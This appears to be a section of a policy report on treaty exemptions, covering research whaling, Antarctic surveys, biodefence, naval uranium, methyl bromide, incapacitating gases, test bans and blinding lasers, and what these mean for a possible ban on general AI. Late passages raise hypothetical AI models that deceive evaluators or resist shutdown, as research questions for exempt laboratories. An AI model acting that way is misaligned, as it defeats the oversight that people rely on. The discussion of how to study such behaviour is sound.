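In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote did not change Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, which lets any member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers the government thinks fit. The commission's Scientific Committee comments on each proposal first, but its comments are not binding. The International Court of Justice later noted that when the committee's members disagree, it generally doesn't adopt the majority's view.

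Japan at first objected to the moratorium, which freed it from the new limits, then withdrew the objection under American pressure over fishing rights. It began killing whales in the Antarctic under research permits in 1987/88, the first season after its commercial whaling there ended. The International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* gives the numbers:

| Antarctic seasons | Whales killed under Japanese permits, season by season | Total |
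|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 to 1994/95 | 273, 241, 330, 327, 288, 330, 330, 330 | 2,449 |
| 1995/96 to 2004/05 | 440, 440, 438, 389, 439, 444, 452, 441, 443, 441 | 4,367 |
| 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 866, 511, 551, 681, 508, 173, 267, 103, 251 | 3,911 |
| 2014/15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 335, 335, 333, 334 | 1,337 |

The total by 2019, including the North Pacific permits that Japan added in 1994, was about 17,600 whales, or some 550 a year. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts only 840 under Japanese permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, or 27 a year. Greater scientific interest is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase just when commercial whaling stopped. Iceland also killed about 90 whales a year under permits from 1986 to 1989. It exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), although the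 commission had asked members to use them mainly at home.

The moratorium still greatly reduced Japan's Antarctic catch. Japanese ships killed 1,941 whales a season there in the last two commercial seasons, and less than half that number in even the worst permit year.

Australia sued in 2010 over JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic programme, which had started in 2005 and had no end date. Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the science, and that a court should step in only if the decision was arbitrary or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted the stricter standard that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

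The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by 12 votes to four. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges asked whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They looked at things an outsider can check, such as how the programme had chosen its sample sizes, how many whales it actually killed, what it published and when it would end. They declined to define "scientific research" or to rule on how important the objectives were.

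JARPA II passed the first part of the court's test but failed the second. Japan had roughly doubled the target for minke whales to 850 a year and added 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, although the objectives overlapped heavily with those of the previous programme. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could reduce these targets. In seven seasons the ships killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in 2012/13 they killed only 103 minkes. Japan said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catches, which suggested to the judges that the targets had been too high. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

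Two other findings matter for anyone drafting an exemption. Selling the meat didn't disqualify the programme, and neither did officials' other motives, as long as the research alone could justify its scale. By 13 votes to three, the court found that Japan had followed the procedure for submitting its plans, even though the programme broke the moratorium every year.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected that reviewing a programme's design was the Scientific Committee's job. Yusuf also thought it inconsistent to call the whaling scientific research but not "for purposes of" research. He had a point about expertise, but the committee had no power to stop a programme.

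Japan obeyed the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice* stressed that the court hadn't rejected lethal methods as such and had expected Japan to consider its reasoning when granting future permits. Japan then designed a smaller programme, but expert reviewers concluded that the proposal didn't demonstrate a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about research on "living resources of the sea" from the court's jurisdiction, according to the ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015). Its ships killed 335 whales that season. A group of governments protested in a statement published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, with no visible effect on the catch.

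Japan eventually left the convention openly, announcing that it would resume commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stop killing whales in the Antarctic (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018). Its commercial whalers caught 326 whales in 2025, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*, compared with 640 in the last full year of permits. Japanese researchers still visit the Antarctic, where they now count and tag whales and take small tissue samples, according to the Government of Japan's *Japan’s Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans*.

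Japan killed about half as many whales after it abandoned the whaling ban as it had while using the research exemption. But demand for whale meat had collapsed by then, whereas a country that left an AI ban would find demand for AI growing.

### Seismic surveys in Antarctica

The research exemption is harder to monitor in Antarctica than in whaling, where the permits left a count of the whales killed. Antarctic Treaty members have to judge whether someone intends to use a map for research or for mining.

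Article 7 of the Antarctic Treaty's 1991 Madrid Protocol, in force since 1998, prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The Wilson Center points out that the protocol doesn't define scientific research. Each government judges whether its own expeditions count as research, and because the treaty's members decide by consensus, it can also block a decision against itself.

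The dispute concerns Rosgeologia, Russia's state geology company. Its survey ships map the layers of rock under the seabed by sending sound down and recording the echoes. Academic geologists use such data to study how continents broke apart, and oil companies use them to decide where to drill. Rosgeologia announced in 2020 that it had surveyed 4,400 kilometres of lines in the Riiser-Larsen Sea to assess the area's oil and gas potential, according to S&P Global. That year it also estimated the potential oil and gas off East Antarctica at 70 billion tons. *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026), an investigation by South Africa's Daily Maverick, reports that the company has surveyed the Southern Ocean almost every year since the ban began.

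Rosgeologia insists that it follows Article 7 strictly (ROGTEC Magazine, *Rosgeology Conducts Scientific Activities in Antarctica in Strict Accordance With International Agreements*). Researchers have used its ship's data to study the origins of an undersea plateau, which gives the claim some support, but Daily Maverick (2025) found that the polar subsidiary's 2022 report also described tracking "mineral resource potential" for the government. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, calls the surveys prospecting. Daily Maverick reports that he relies on an abandoned 1988 mining agreement, which defined prospecting as identifying areas of mineral potential for possible exploration and development. The protocol's drafters did not copy that definition, which could have prevented the dispute.

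Secrecy has made the argument worse. Russia told the treaty meeting in May 2026 that the survey ship Akademik Alexander Karpinsky had done seismic work off an unclaimed part of Antarctica in the 2024–25 season. Its tracking signal placed it in or near the Baltic for that whole season. Daily Maverick concludes that the ship faked its position, and an Estonian official confirmed one such case from September 2024. A scientific expedition has no obvious reason to hide, but this ship is under American sanctions, which give it one, so the false signals don't prove that the crew was looking for oil.

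No government submitted a paper about the surveys to the 2026 meeting. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) doesn't mention mineral activity, though it records an American inspection of stations, including Russian ones, and a resolution urging members to share information better. Inspectors at a station can't see what a ship is doing hundreds of kilometres away. Most of the pressure on Russia has come from the American sanctions and from questions to British ministers, one of whom told Parliament that the ban was "very clear", according to Daily Maverick (2024).

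Nobody has mined anything in Antarctica, so the ban still serves its main purpose. Chatham House's *Russia’s approach to Antarctica and the Southern Ocean* interprets the surveys as contingency planning in case the treaty system collapses. If it did, Russia would know where to drill first. An exempt AI laboratory could give its government a similar head start by using small experiments to work out how to train a forbidden model, without ever training one.

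### Biological defence

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, includes its exemption in the definition of the offence. Under Article I, members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep a small sample of a dangerous germ, but a government would struggle to justify keeping tonnes of it. Because the article doesn't list specific germs, it also covers any invented later. But each government judges its own justification, and the convention has no inspectors.

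A second clause forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It contains no exemption for protective work.

On 4 September 2001, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly run projects close to the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet-designed germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant, which made only harmless material, to learn whether terrorists could do the same. Another agency planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, so that it could test a vaccine. Officials said the projects were all defensive and consistent with the convention.

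The bomb raised the hardest legal question. Critics argued that a country may not build a biological bomb even to study it, because the second clause has no protective exemption. The government's defenders replied that a copy made for study isn't "designed" for hostile purposes. The article's structure seems to favour the critics, but their reading would stop a country from testing its defences against a device it had good reason to fear. The defenders' reading makes legality depend on intentions, which other governments can't inspect, and Washington would hardly have accepted that answer if it had found the same projects in Iraq.

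Members had promised to describe their defensive programmes to one another every year, but the United States hadn't included these. Six weeks before the report, the United States had also rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced inspections. The newspaper's sources said it did so partly to keep such projects secret.

A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most experts considered the allegation baseless, but without an inspectorate, a laboratory has no routine way to prove its innocence.

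The exemption may also have armed an attacker. Soon after the newspaper's report, somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. Congress responded to the attacks by raising civilian biodefence spending from about $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion the next year, so many more people were soon handling dangerous germs for protective reasons.

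### Uranium for submarines

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets them withdraw material from the agency's checks for military uses other than weapons, which in practice means submarine fuel.

A government must explain why the use breaks none of its promises, agree an arrangement with the IAEA, and tell the agency the amount and composition of the material. Checks resume when the material returns to peaceful use. But the arrangement cannot require the agency to approve the military activity or to learn anything classified about it. Inspectors would know how much uranium had gone into a submarine programme, but would have to rely on the navy's account of what happened to it there.

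No country has yet removed material under the provision, which makes it the least used of these exemptions. Brazil and Australia will probably be the first to test it. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine that will run on low-enriched uranium, and in 2022 it began negotiating special procedures under its own version of the rule. Australia is acquiring its submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States. They will use weapon-grade uranium, probably several hundred kilograms in each reactor. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

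Australia responds that the reactors will arrive as sealed units that it will never refuel, and that it won't enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Brazil's uranium would be less dangerous, but because Brazil makes its own fuel, the uranium would move between naval and civilian plants. China argues that the provision was not meant to cover giving weapon-grade uranium to Australia, and that all the agency's members should decide. Australia is not due to receive its first submarine until the early 2030s, and as of 2026 the terms are still in dispute.

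Those terms will matter to other countries. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build nuclear-powered ships, and in late 2025 President Trump backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. A less trusted government will ask for whatever secrecy the agency accepts from Australia, which few people suspect of wanting a bomb.

### Exempt AI laboratories and armed forces

An AI treaty that let each government license its own safety laboratories would repeat Article VIII almost exactly. MIRI's draft avoids this by putting exemptions to a vote. The more useful lesson from the whaling case is that reviewers should ask whether the research requires a training run of the proposed size. Nearly any large run can count as safety research, since people will learn something about safety from it, but its size is harder to justify.

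Suppose a national laboratory wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, to study whether capable models resist shutdown. A reviewer following the court's approach would ask how the laboratory chose 10^26, whether an existing model would show the same behaviour, and when the project ends. If the laboratory later trained five such models and published only two papers about shutdown, the reviewer would have good grounds to refuse a sixth.

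The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic research whaling in 2014, 27 years after Japan issued the first permits. The species had survived, so even a late ruling could help protect it. If AI permits were reviewed only after training, five forbidden models would already exist by the time of a ruling. The review therefore has to come before training, and each permit should probably cover a single model.

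Military AI would be harder to review. A government might accept something like the submarine rule, under which inspectors count the chips in a sealed military data centre but don't ask what they are computing. In a year, a centre with 16,000 H100s could train a model with about 500 times the compute that MIRI's limit allows, even with every chip accounted for. Losses would also be harder to detect than with uranium. If fuel goes missing from a submarine programme, less comes back than went in, but somebody can copy a model's weights out of a sealed building and leave the original in place.

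Some secrecy would be legitimate in both kinds of work. A safety laboratory shouldn't publish the weights of a dangerous model, or a training method that would let others build one cheaply. But outsiders would then struggle to tell a careful laboratory from one with something to hide. The American germ projects were in roughly this position in 2001. One compromise would be to keep the models secret but give foreign inspectors the research question, the amount of computation and the names of the people with access.

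These details matter because the exempt activity is often physically the same as the forbidden one. A survey ship collects the same data for a geologist as for an oil company, and training a superhuman hacking model produces the same model even if the purpose is to study how to contain it. An exemption for military logistics would raise the same problem, since a model that can plan for shortages, weather and an enemy's actions can plan most other things. Some safety research avoids this problem because researchers can study the internal workings of existing models, or test ways of monitoring them, without training anything stronger. An exemption limited to that work would be much easier to police than one for "safety research" in general.

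People also build careers on exemptions. The Institute of Cetacean Research was founded in 1987, the year Japan began issuing it Antarctic whaling permits, and sales of whale meat helped pay for its research. Daily Maverick reports that Pavel Lunev, who ran Rosgeologia's polar subsidiary, became head of Russia's Antarctic programme in 2023 and in 2025 was on the delegations that vetoed a marine reserve and protection for emperor penguins. An exempt AI laboratory would employ many of the best researchers in a field closed everywhere else. When its permit came up for renewal, the regulator would have to ask experts whether the work was still necessary, and most of the qualified experts would work at the laboratory.

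A laboratory exempt from the ban might defend both the ban and its own exemption, because it would lose its monopoly if everyone could train large models. The ban could then stay in law for a long time while the laboratory continued the forbidden work. A defence contractor that had built its products on an exempt model would have much the same interest.

### Why an AI ban may need exemptions anyway

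Dean Ball argues that nobody can establish by speculation whether superintelligence is safe. His point matters most for a ban that ends only when scientists agree that it is. Experiments on weak models may not be enough, because a model that can't plan a deception will pass every test for deception, and its results reveal little about a model that can. Without any exempt research, the members could never honestly meet the condition, so the ban would either last forever or end because people lost patience. Ending it out of impatience could be worse than having no ban, since developers would restart with better chips and little new knowledge of how to control what they built.

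Drift is another reason for a research exemption, because a regulator needs to know what legal models will soon be able to do. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, an exempt laboratory that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP today can study roughly what every company will be able to build legally with 10^24 FLOP next year. If they become three times more efficient each year, the regulator gets about two years' warning. An agency without such a laboratory would learn about dangerous abilities from products already on sale, and could not lower the limit in time.

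Governments also have to prepare for people who ignore the ban. A biological weapons treaty with no protective exemption would have outlawed much vaccine research, and few countries would have signed it. Under an AI ban, someone would likewise have to know what an illegally trained model could do to a power grid and how to stop it. AI defences might have to be about as capable as the models they defend against.

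Some exemptions are needed to get countries to join. Italy and other European states were interested in nuclear-powered ships when diplomats negotiated the nuclear rules in the 1960s, and they accepted inspections partly because the rules left room for such ships. Scher and colleagues warn that countries might likewise refuse an AI treaty that opened their military computers to foreigners, or sign it and cheat. If an exemption were declared and covered a known number of chips, the other members could at least count them and reduce the exemption later, as governments did with exemptions for some ozone-destroying chemicals.

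This case is strong enough that a ban with no exemptions would probably be a mistake. But it only supports exemptions up to a certain size, and the whaling record can mislead people about how large they can safely be. Japan's research whaling killed 14% as many whales in its first season as Japan's commercial whaling had in its last, and a whale population can survive a small hunt. A ban that cut the number of projects building superintelligence from seven to one would achieve the same 86% reduction, but the remaining project could still cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. An exemption for studying models somewhat above the limit needs its own ceiling, which the laboratory's government can't raise.

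## Older prohibitions that held or grew stricter

A list of bans that people reinterpreted or filled with exemptions is weak evidence of how often bans erode, because a ban that erodes makes a better story than one that holds. Suppose ten out of 100 bans erode, and writers describe eight of those ten but only four of the 90 that hold. Two-thirds of the bans a reader hears about will have eroded, although the true rate is 10%.

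Counting every ban equally would mislead in the other direction. A treaty has prohibited nuclear weapons on the seabed since 1972, and nobody is known to have broken it, but submarines were always a better place to put them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. A ban on general AI would require a great deal, so the most relevant precedents are bans on things that people badly wanted.

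### What the treaty counts measure

Researchers have counted how often governments withdraw from treaties, but not how often treaties are hollowed out. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) found about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, a low rate given that many of these treaties have dozens of members. But withdrawal is public, and a government that has already hollowed out a treaty has less reason to leave it.

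The eight agreements that Finke surveyed show that withdrawals can be a misleading sign of whether a treaty is working. Members have withdrawn from four of them, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which only North Korea has left. Nobody has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that his country had violated it. Finke also chose the eight for their resemblance to an AI agreement, so they aren't a representative sample. He cites a larger study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau that compared notice periods for withdrawal in 86 agreements, but its data don't show whether the treaties kept working.

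*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the broadest study of treaty outcomes and combines evidence from 224 earlier studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to help. This is discouraging for an AI treaty, but a treaty that never worked is different from one that worked and then eroded. The results also depend on which treaties researchers had chosen to study.

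Nobody knows how often bans are hollowed out. The four cases below are as biased a sample as the eroded bans, since each held or grew stricter in at least some respects. They are useful mainly for working out what helped these bans hold.

### Two exemptions for one pesticide

Methyl bromide, a gas used to kill pests in soil, warehouses and cargo, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, with some exemptions. One exemption was for "critical" uses, for which a government had to show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no feasible alternative, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

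The amounts approved under this exemption fell almost every year after 2005, according to figures in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the protocol's technical and economic panel (TEAP). In 2005, though, a critic could reasonably have called the ban hollow. The members had approved 16,050 tonnes for that year, and the United States alone got 9,553 tonnes, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. American companies also had almost 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, although the rules allowed new production only if existing stocks were insufficient.

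| Year | Approved for developed countries (tonnes) | Approved for developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

A government that wanted to keep an exemption had to apply again and explain what it was doing to find alternatives. A committee of specialists, who had to disclose their interests, compared each request with the last approved amount and recommended a figure. The members then decided together. The whaling convention, by contrast, let each government issue permits to its own whalers.

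Most of the decline came from governments asking for less each year, as growers switched to other fumigants, steam or soilless growing. Having to apply repeatedly probably sped up the switch, but the alternatives might have spread anyway. Outright refusals explain only a small part of the decline. Until 2013 the members usually approved 14% to 20% less than developed countries had asked for.

The last user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the provincial government had ruled out the main alternative fumigants to protect groundwater. Its yearly request stayed at just over five tonnes for about a decade. Canada received 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and promised not to apply for 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. In June 2025 Canadian regulators cancelled all use of methyl bromide on soil, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide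 and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used in quarantine to keep pests from crossing borders, or to treat goods shortly before export. This exemption has no cap or expiry date, and no committee approves each use. According to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, and the gas's concentration in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

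The United States is the only member that classifies soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine. It reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009. Other members treated the same use as controlled and phased it out through the critical-use process. Canada had to justify a few tonnes for its strawberry nursery every year, while an American nursery could avoid that process because its government classified the treatment as quarantine.

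One exemption for methyl bromide was reviewed yearly and disappeared in about 20 years. Another in the same treaty, for quarantine and pre-export treatment, has no yearly review and still covers thousands of tonnes. The shared chemical and treaty make this an unusually good comparison, though an imperfect one, because some quarantine pests are hard to kill in other ways and importing countries may insist on methyl bromide. TEAP expects some quarantine use to continue for a long time, but thinks several alternatives are at least as effective for treating goods before export.

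New Zealand shows that a government can reduce use even under the open-ended exemption. Its quarantine and pre-shipment use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, after it tightened its own rules and exporters began treating logs with another gas or stripping the bark. But some of the fumigation moved to India.

The tonnages also cover only what governments report. TEAP cites research that found roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions in China, so the official decline may overstate the ban's success.

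### Knockout gas and the police exemption

In October 2002 Russian special forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. The gas killed 125 people, according to *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* (Quinn, 2022). The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids toxic chemicals as weapons but makes an exception for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The exception clearly covers tear gas, but it was less clear whether it also allowed police to use drugs that act on the brain, such as fentanyl.

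The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so an army might develop a new chemical weapon and call it police equipment. In 2021 the convention's members voted to close part of this gap. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records their decision that spraying such chemicals into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement. Scientific advisers to the OPCW, which oversees the convention, had warned that a sprayed drug has a very small safety margin because police can't control how much each person breathes in.

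The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Russia, China and Iran were among the 10 that voted against. Before the vote, Russia had objected in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) that the proposal neither defined nor listed the chemicals. Russia argued that police commonly spray tear gas too, and that companies were developing inhaled medicines that act on the brain. It also thought the proposal created new obligations, which would require a formal amendment.

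The complaint about definitions had some merit. After the vote, Russia's envoy said the decision affected about 10,000 substances, according to TASS. But the decision concerns only law enforcement, so it doesn't affect medicine, and chemists could have evaded a fixed list by designing a substance that wasn't on it.

The demand for an amendment mattered more, because a single opposing vote can block an amendment to the convention. An interpretation needs only two-thirds of the members voting if they can't reach consensus. The supporters could therefore tighten the ban over Russia's objections by reinterpreting it, as others have done elsewhere to loosen a ban. But later practice settles a treaty's meaning only if the members agree, so Russia can argue that the decision doesn't bind it.

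Most supporters gave up little. Germany and Switzerland had already said in 2013 that they allowed only riot-control agents for law enforcement, and the United States had said that it wasn't developing incapacitating chemicals. OPCW (2021) reported that the number of sponsors grew from 32 in March 2021 to 52 by the vote. Getting 85 votes would have been much harder if dozens of police forces had been using these chemicals every week.

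The decision also leaves gaps. According to Quinn, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted it to cover other means of delivery and chemicals that act on other parts of the body. Enforcement remains difficult. The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* described the decision as partly a response to fears that Iran and Russia were developing such chemicals for offensive use. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from a Washington think tank that campaigns against Iran's government, cites allegations that Iran used chemicals on protesters in January 2026.

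### From limits on nuclear tests to zero

The first nuclear test ban, signed in 1963 by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The three countries kept testing underground for almost three decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

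Later agreements made the limits on nuclear testing stricter. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. During talks on a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s, the nuclear powers considered permitting very small explosions. American officials favoured a limit equivalent to four pounds of TNT, while France wanted a hundred tonnes or more. In August 1995 both countries accepted a limit of zero, and the other nuclear powers followed.

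Under the zero-yield standard, a test may not produce any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Scientists may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives, as long as no such reaction starts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear explosion" without defining one, so the zero-yield standard depends on the negotiating history and on what governments have said since. Opponents in the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999, argued that Russia might read it differently.

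A limit of zero avoids any argument about why it should be four pounds rather than five, but it is hard to verify. The treaty's monitoring network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and often detects smaller ones, but it can't rule out an explosion of a few kilograms in a steel container. American officials said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping to zero. In February 2026 they accused China of conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The monitoring organisation had recorded two tiny seismic events on the day of the alleged test but couldn't determine their cause.

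The ban is also weaker in law than in practice. It isn't in force, because it lacks nine of the 44 national ratifications it requires. Russia cancelled its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

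Even so, countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by 1996, whereas by early 2026 only North Korea was known to have conducted any this century. A large explosion is easy to detect, so cheating on a useful scale is risky. The established nuclear powers could also maintain their weapons without new tests, using laboratory experiments, supercomputers and data from old tests. This made the ban much easier for them to accept than for a country starting from nothing.

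The test ban permits simulation, and better simulation has weakened the ban's effect on weapons development without any change to the text. Whether that counts as hollowing out depends on what the ban was for. The ban has largely ended nuclear explosions, but a government that also hoped the weapons would slowly become unreliable, or that nobody could improve them, has less reason to be satisfied.

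### A weapon banned before armies adopted it

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although the technology already worked. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. But no army had issued such weapons widely or built its tactics around them. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser later that year.

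The ban on blinding laser weapons, a protocol to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, took effect in 1998 and has more than 100 members. It covers the use and transfer of these weapons, but not their development or possession. No army is known to have adopted them on a large scale since then.

Blinding lasers were easy to give up because they had little military value. A soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot him. Governments also didn't want to care for thousands of blind veterans if the other side copied the weapon, and the Red Cross and human rights groups acted before manufacturers and officers had much to lose.

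The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons permits lasers for measuring distance, guiding missiles and damaging optical equipment, even if they accidentally blind someone. That exemption now covers far more powerful lasers than it did in 1995, including ones that burn through drones. Such a laser could blind a person a long way off, but it is legal if nobody designed it for that purpose. The ban has held so far because armies buy these lasers to destroy drones. If an army began aiming them at people's eyes, its lawyers would probably argue that the lasers were not "specifically designed" to blind.

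### Which of these conditions an AI ban would have

A ban on general AI would start with some of the conditions that helped in these cases, and drafters could add others:

| Condition | Where it seems to have helped most | At the start of an AI ban | As permitted tools improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for the banned thing | Methyl bromide, nuclear tests | Good for many ordinary uses | Better, but increasingly similar to general AI |
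| Low value of the banned thing | Blinding lasers, incapacitating gas | Absent | Still absent |
| Outside review of exemptions | Methyl bromide | Possible if drafters require it | Harder, because applicants can point to useful results |
| Exemptions that expire | Methyl bromide | Easy to write | More costly to let expire |
| A line that is easy to see | Large nuclear tests | Present only for big training runs | Weaker, because smaller runs are enough |

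Substitutes may not help an AI ban for long, because a company that keeps improving its licensed AI tools may eventually have general AI. Sterilising soil with steam instead of methyl bromide carries no such risk, since improving the steam treatment will never produce methyl bromide. Good AI tools do reduce the need for exemptions, because a hospital with an excellent diagnostic program has less reason to want anything stronger. But investors and generals can also see from these tools how much more they might gain from stronger ones.

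Expiry dates are the easiest feature to copy. Each permit for an oversized training run could lapse after a year, and an international committee could publish the total exempt compute, as TEAP publishes tonnages. But that compute would have to shrink much faster than the pesticide tonnage did. Between 2005 and 2014, the tonnage approved for developed countries fell by about 32% a year. If exempt compute fell at the same rate while training methods became three times as efficient each year, exempt laboratories would have nearly 600 times as much effective compute after nine years. If research restrictions held the efficiency gain to 1.3 times a year, their effective compute would fall by about two-thirds.

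A farmer also uses up the methyl bromide that a permit allows, but a laboratory would still have its model after its permit expired. Regulators would therefore need to specify in the permit who may use the model afterwards and when the laboratory must delete it. Inspectors could watch someone delete one copy but would struggle to prove that no others existed.

Outside review would be worthwhile but harder to staff than the methyl bromide committee, which could draw on scientists who had tested alternatives in many countries. Most qualified AI experts would work for the exempt laboratories.

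Members of an AI treaty could also copy the chemical weapons vote, in which a large majority tightened the ban through interpretation and no single member had a veto. A large majority could loosen a ban the same way, so the treaty would need to limit such votes to interpretations that make the ban stricter.

Blinding lasers are a poor precedent for banning general AI, because companies already sell systems they describe as close to it, and more than a billion people use AI. They are a somewhat better precedent for banning only superintelligence. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence for their job or medical care, so banning it now would take less away from people than banning it after companies had started selling it. But armies could give up blinding lasers without much regret, and it is difficult to imagine a government giving up superintelligence as easily if it believed a rival was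 about to build it.

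## How limits on AI already in force have moved

Governments and companies began changing their limits on AI almost as soon as they had set them. Anyone can compare dated versions of the EU's AI Act, American limits on chip exports, and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these bans general AI, though the AI Act bans some narrower uses. The chip limits depend on numerical thresholds that engineers can design around, and both companies have at some point promised to stop developing a model if their safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

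### Exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and imposes duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applications. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. A company that met those duties could lawfully sell a superintelligent system in the EU.

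Negotiators widened the exemptions in the EU's AI Act before it passed. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to exempt systems used exclusively for military purposes. The final text also exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, even if a private company runs them. Member governments wanted this partly because the EU's treaties make national security their own responsibility. The Act doesn't define national security, so how it applies to a program that searches phone records for terrorists could depend on whether the police or an intelligence agency runs it.

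The research exemption also came later. It covers models made only for scientific research, and any research, testing or development before a product goes on sale, except tests in real-world conditions. That suits a law about products, because a hiring program can't reject applicants until an employer has bought it. A ban on general AI with the same exemption would hardly ban anything, because the danger could arise during training or while the developer used the model internally.

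The Act's final ban on live facial recognition is looser than the version Parliament voted for but stricter than the Commission's original proposal. The Commission proposed to stop police from using the technology in public places, except to find victims, to prevent an imminent attack or to catch suspects in 32 kinds of crime. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to delete the exceptions. Governments insisted on restoring them, and the final Act has similar exceptions, but the one for catching suspects covers only 16 kinds of crime. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Parliament also won some new bans, including one on software that reads employees' emotions, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons.

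These changes came before the ban existed, so they didn't hollow it out. They do suggest that interior ministries, which got most of what they wanted on facial recognition in the last days of the talks, would be among the first to ask for exemptions from a ban on general AI.

### The Act's computing threshold

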